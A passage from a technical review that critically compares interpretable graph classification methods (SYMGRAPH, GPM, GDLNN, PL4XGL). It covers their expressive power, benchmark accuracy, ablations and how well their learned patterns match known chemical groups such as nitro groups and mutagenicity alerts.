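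*LogicXGNN*, an earlier paper by the same group, used this hash and described it as equal in expressive power to standard GNNs. That is true of the hash on any one graph, but not of the whole procedure once it extracts subgraphs.

In the proposition's other case, features swap between orbits, and message passing with enough layers can often detect this too. SYMGRAPH's code finds orbits by Weisfeiler-Leman hashing, so it merges positions that the hashing cannot separate, even if no symmetry exchanges them.

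Orbits can even merge molecules that message passing separates. For example, seen from the middle carbon, the chains O–N–C–C–F and F–N–C–C–O both have one nitrogen and one carbon in the inner orbit, and one oxygen and one fluorine in the outer orbit. The record doesn't show which outer atom is bonded to which inner atom, whereas a two-layer GIN can preserve this information. Grouping the bonds as well separates these two chains, because only the first has an N–O bond.

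The proposition about predicate counts covers minimum, maximum and mean readouts, but not sums. It relies on comparing one copy of a motif with several separate copies, and does not address the reverse case, where a mean separates two graphs but the counts are equal. This can happen when a local tree puts two different neighbourhoods in the same leaf.

### Accuracy, ablations and speed

The table shows mean accuracy in per cent over five random seeds, as Geng and colleagues measured it.

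| Model | PROTEINS | Mutagenicity | NCI1 | BBBP | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 68.5 | 83.0 | 81.2 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| KerGNN | 70.6 | 72.2 | 67.4 | 82.4 | 69.0 |
| LogiX-GIN | 72.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| SYMGRAPH, single tree | 72.9 | 81.4 | 76.8 | 87.1 | 82.6 |
| SYMGRAPH, random forest | 78.9 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 89.5 | 90.5 |

The random forest beat GIN on every dataset in the table, but the single tree, which is easier to read, beat GIN only on PROTEINS. On Mutagenicity, the forest scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the tree and 1.8 points higher than GIN.

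Geng and colleagues interpret the forest's lead as evidence that SYMGRAPH captures patterns that message passing cannot. This does not follow for Mutagenicity, where Pellizzoni and colleagues found that three rounds of 1-WL separate almost all the molecules. The message-passing networks may also have been at a disadvantage, since they had only 32 neurons per layer and their training was stopped based on training accuracy.

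The comparison also leaves out random forests trained on extended-connectivity fingerprints (ECFP), an obvious baseline that chemists have used for years. *TopoFormer* (2026) describes how ECFP repeatedly hashes each atom's surroundings up to a chosen radius. According to *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026), such fingerprints can give forests a strong advantage when data are scarce. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* reports that GNNs often improve on these fingerprints only modestly. Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of SYMGRAPH's accuracy comes from orbits and learned leaves, and how much would come from any forest that uses local fragments.

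The ablations answer part of this question. On Mutagenicity, the forest's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 81.6% when SYMGRAPH grouped features by distance from the central atom instead of by orbit. It fell to 83.4% when SYMGRAPH recorded only whether a predicate occurred, not how often, and to 82.8% without the evolutionary search. The largest drop was on PROTEINS, where the single tree's accuracy fell by 6.2 points without counts. But no ablation replaced the hash of the local subgraph with one based on the computation tree, which would have measured the benefit of going beyond 1-WL.

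On Mutagenicity, SYMGRAPH took about 350 seconds on a desktop processor, compared with about 7,300 for LogiX-GIN and 1,300 for GIN. Geng and colleagues report speedups of 10 to 100 times over other self-explainable methods, but SYMGRAPH was only about three to four times as fast as KerGNN on Mutagenicity, NCI1 and BBBP.

### The chemical groups in the rules

On Mutagenicity, SYMGRAPH's predicates included aromatic nitro groups, nitroso groups and three-membered rings containing an atom other than carbon. All three are known to take part in reactions that damage DNA. On BBBP, they included carboxylic acids, hemiacetals and branched molecules with several OH groups, which fit chemists' understanding of why some compounds fail to cross the blood–brain barrier.

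SYMGRAPH can describe a nitro group precisely. The atoms within two bonds of either oxygen form a star, with the nitrogen at the centre and two oxygens and a carbon at the tips, whatever else is attached to the carbon. A predicate for that star is therefore a sharp pattern in the sense used here, except that the hash does not mark the atom from which the bonds are counted.

Aromatic rings are harder to describe because opposite atoms in a benzene ring are three bonds apart, so no subgraph with a radius of two bonds contains the whole ring. A rule for aromatic nitro groups must therefore rely on bond labels or on an open section of the ring.

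The predicates fix the shape but can also leave some elements unspecified. In one example from BBBP, a particular position must hold an oxygen, and at least two of four surrounding bonds must join carbon to carbon, while the other two can be of any type. A chemist can see exactly what this rule allows, but no single labelled subgraph describes it.

With a single tree, the rules are the classifier itself, so they cannot misrepresent it. The random forest is the most accurate version, but Geng and colleagues offer only a ranking of its most important predicates, not readable rules. They also chose the chemical examples by hand and did not report what share of all predicates matched known groups.

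On BAMultiShapes, Geng and colleagues could check the rules against the planted ones. A tree with five levels gave three clauses for class 1, which contains graphs with exactly two of the three shapes (house, grid and wheel). Two clauses described correct combinations, such as a grid and a wheel without a house. The third required a house but excluded only one predicate for wheels and one for grids, so a graph with only a house could satisfy it. They report that a tree with ten levels recovers the full rules.

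### Sampling walks

In January 2025, Zehong Wang, Zheyuan Zhang and colleagues presented the Neural Graph Pattern Machine (GPM) in a paper also called *Beyond Message Passing*. GPM samples random walks instead of using a fixed list of subgraphs.

GPM keeps two records of each walk. The semantic path lists the features of the nodes in the order of the walk. The anonymous path ignores the features and numbers each node when it first appears. For example, the walk A–B–C–A–D becomes 0, 1, 2, 0, 3, and the repeated 0 shows that the walk went around a triangle. GPM encodes the two records separately and combines them into one vector:

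$$p = \rho_s(w) + \lambda\, \rho_a(\phi)$$

where $w$ is the semantic path, $\phi$ is the anonymous path, $\rho_s$ and $\rho_a$ are small neural networks, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the structural part.

Each vector therefore represents a route through the graph, but not a complete subgraph. It omits any edge that the walk does not cross, so the path 0, 1, 2 is the same on a triangle and on a chain. Longer walks can reveal the difference. A three-step walk on an isolated triangle has a 1 in 4 chance of returning to its start, which is impossible on a six-node ring. Larger rings are harder to find, since a six-step walk on an isolated six-node ring has only a 1 in 32 chance of going all the way round. GPM uses walks of two, four, six and eight steps, with 16 walks per graph in training and 128 for predictions.

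If the reconstruction conjecture holds, GPM can in theory distinguish any two non-isomorphic connected graphs, given enough sufficiently long walks. The conjecture states that a graph with at least three nodes is determined by the subgraphs left after deleting each node in turn. Zehong Wang and colleagues acknowledge that short walks cannot fully replace a long one, because the numbering restarts with each walk. In practice, GPM distinguished every graph in three difficult test sets, including 15 graphs of 25 nodes each that the 3-WL test cannot separate.

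After GPM encodes the walks, a transformer, a network that combines items using learned attention weights, updates each walk's vector with information from the others. GPM then averages all the vectors before making its prediction. It pools walks instead of neighbours, but a single coordinate of the final vector can still respond to many different combinations of walks.

GPM reached 82.7% accuracy on IMDB-Binary, compared with 73.3% for GIN, but on COLLAB, a set of scientific collaboration graphs, GPM scored 80.7% and GIN 80.6%. Removing the anonymous paths, which record structure explicitly, lowered GPM's accuracy by 2.4 points on COLLAB and by 0.6 points on a large shopping network. The paths therefore helped, but much of the accuracy came from other information.

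The evidence for GPM's explanations is thin. For one molecule, Zehong Wang and colleagues show the nine walks with the highest attention weights, which include stars and rings, and they give a similar example with triangles from a shopping network. They did not test whether deleting these structures changed the predictions. The explanations also require a version of GPM that predicts from a special summary vector instead of the average.

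### Small programs as the first layer

In *GDLNN*, Jeon and Park (2025) replaced the first layer of a network with programs that describe subgraphs. A program lists some nodes, the edges between them, and a range of allowed values for each feature. The corresponding unit outputs 1 if the pattern occurs anywhere in the graph and 0 otherwise. For instance, a program for carbamates could require a carbon with edges to one nitrogen and two different oxygens.

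A program can require edges but cannot forbid them, so a program for a chain of three nodes also matches a triangle. A unit outputs only 0 or 1, so it also cannot distinguish a molecule with one nitro group from a molecule with three. Jeon and Park suggest counting the matches instead, but this would make predictions slower.

To find a program, GDLNN starts with an exact description of one training graph. It then removes nodes or edges, or widens the allowed ranges, until any further change would lower the score

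$$\frac{\text{matching graphs with the right label}}{\text{all matching graphs} + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ controls how general the programs become. Suppose one program matches 9 graphs, all with the right label, and a broader one matches 20, of which 18 have the right label. With $\epsilon = 1$, the stricter program scores higher, at 0.90 against 0.86. With $\epsilon = 35$, which is about 1% of the number of training molecules in Mutagenicity, the broader program scores higher, at 0.33 against 0.20. Jeon and Park choose the value that works best on validation data.

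GDLNN widens a range by removing either the lower or the upper limit at each step, which can produce odd patterns. In Mutagenicity, every atom has a single feature, presumably a number that stands for its element. If nitrogen had the number 4, removing the upper limit would also admit every element with a higher number, however different its chemistry.

The programs are readable, but an ordinary multi-layer perceptron combines their outputs. GDLNN mines one program per training graph and can keep them all, which would mean about 3,500 programs on Mutagenicity. To explain a prediction, Jeon and Park use LIME, a method that estimates which inputs mattered most to a model. LIME selected between 5 and 1,000 programs, and a chemist would probably struggle to use a list of 1,000 exact patterns as an explanation.

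PL4XGL, an earlier system, avoids this mixing by classifying each graph with its single best program. It reached 76.9% accuracy on Mutagenicity, compared with 81.1% for GDLNN and 81.0% for GIN in the same tests. As with SYMGRAPH's tree and forest, combining many patterns improved accuracy but made the decision harder to read.

GDLNN can also turn the selected programs into a highlighted subgraph by deleting nodes while all those programs still match. Jeon and Park compared these subgraphs with those that SubgraphX, a post-hoc explainer, produced for GIN. They measured how much accuracy fell when each model received only the highlighted subgraph. GDLNN had a clearly better balance between accuracy loss and explanation size on eight of nine datasets.

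However, the two explainers were applied to different models, and the test suits GDLNN because deleting nodes can turn a program off but never on, and the procedure keeps all the selected programs on. The perceptron can also base a prediction on the absence of a pattern, which the highlighted subgraph cannot show.

On BA-2Motifs, GDLNN highlighted the complete house. The PL4XGL program for the same class had only four nodes and three edges, too few to form a house, but it still separated the classes because each node's feature was its number of neighbours. An explicit program can therefore be accurate and easy to read without describing the whole critical structure.

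### The cost of exact matches

Describing subgraphs exactly requires a large vocabulary. The predicates that Geng and colleagues show for BAMultiShapes are numbered as high as 1,378, although the dataset contains only 1,000 graphs and the subgraphs extend just one step from each node. Three of these predicates represent the house, three the wheel and two the grid. Geng and colleagues keep the radius at one or two steps to avoid a vocabulary made up largely of subgraphs that occur in only one graph.

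The same chemical group can also get several different hashes. In dimethyl ether, everything within two bonds of the oxygen forms a chain of three atoms. In ethyl methyl ether the chain has four, and in diethyl ether it has five. SYMGRAPH needs a tree for each shape and has to learn separately how each one relates to the label.

Chemical fingerprints have the same problem. Hash-based folding maps all fragments to a fixed-length vector, such as one with 1,024 or 2,048 entries, so unrelated fragments can share an entry, which is a crude kind of superposition. Sort & Slice instead gives the most common fragments their own entries and drops the rest. According to *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* (2026), it gives consistently better predictions than folding.

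A small change to a molecule can also switch several predicates at once. Adding a methyl group to propanamide's nitrogen changes the subgraphs around two of the five original atoms. The nitrogen's star becomes a fork, and the last carbon's fork becomes a new shape with six atoms. If that shape never occurred in training, SYMGRAPH has no predicate for it and the atom adds nothing to the counts. The final tree still assigns a class, and its output doesn't show that the shape was missing from the training data.

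GDLNN is less sensitive to additions because a program for the amide group still matches after the methyl group is attached. GPM can encode an unseen route because its networks accept any sequence of features, but the resulting vector may not be useful.

Geng and colleagues recognise that exact matching may generalise poorly when features are noisy or the structure varies. For node classification, they therefore use the average features of each orbit directly instead of assigning exact predicates. This version classified every test node correctly on two synthetic datasets. But it still stores features separately for each hash, so it tolerates changes in features better than changes in structure.

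SYMGRAPH still averages continuous features within each orbit, so two tip atoms with charges of −0.6 and −0.2 look the same as two with charges of −0.4 each. GDLNN avoids this averaging by giving each node its own range, but a value just outside the range changes the output from 1 to 0.

### When a looser pattern is better

Some differences between neighbourhoods do not matter chemically, and a pattern that ignores them can apply to more molecules. Functional-class fingerprints (FCFP) describe atoms by properties such as charge or the ability to donate or accept a hydrogen bond, instead of by element. *Multi-RF Fusion with Multi-GNN Blending for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) tested random forests that used such fingerprints on molecules whose skeletons differed from those in training. The forests reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.846, compared with about 0.79 for GIN. The paper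 attributes this partly to patterns that carry over to new skeletons, and partly to the forests' settings and size.

A functional fingerprint tolerates variation because it groups atoms by a property that someone chose in advance, so a chemist can judge whether the grouping makes sense for the task. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2n + m - 3)$, by contrast, accepts carbamates, amidines and phosphates because their weighted sums happen to match.

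Expert systems also use both strict and broad patterns. Derek Nexus, a program that predicts toxicity from rules written by specialists, has 133 alerts for substances that cause mutations in bacteria. *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* notes that some of these alerts are so specific that they cover very few chemicals, while others are much broader. In the paper's two datasets, six mostly general alerts accounted for most of the matches, and fewer than half of the 133 matched any chemical.

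What surrounds a chemical group can matter as much as the group itself. In an analysis of MUTAG, *A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026) treats rings as structures that support the activity of nitro groups and aromatic amines, rather than as warning signs in their own right. Surroundings can also cancel a warning. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* quotes a Derek Nexus comment that anilines, which have an amine attached to a benzene ring, do not cause mutations in the standard bacterial test if they carry a strong or moderate electron-withdrawing group.

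Describing that exception requires an exact pattern for the amine and a looser one for the other group, because many different groups withdraw electrons. It also requires a subgraph large enough to include both groups. If the second group is on the opposite side of the ring, its first atom is five bonds from the amine's nitrogen, but atoms in a subgraph with a radius of two bonds are at most four bonds apart. SYMGRAPH could count the two groups separately, but at that radius no single predicate could establish that they were on the same ring.
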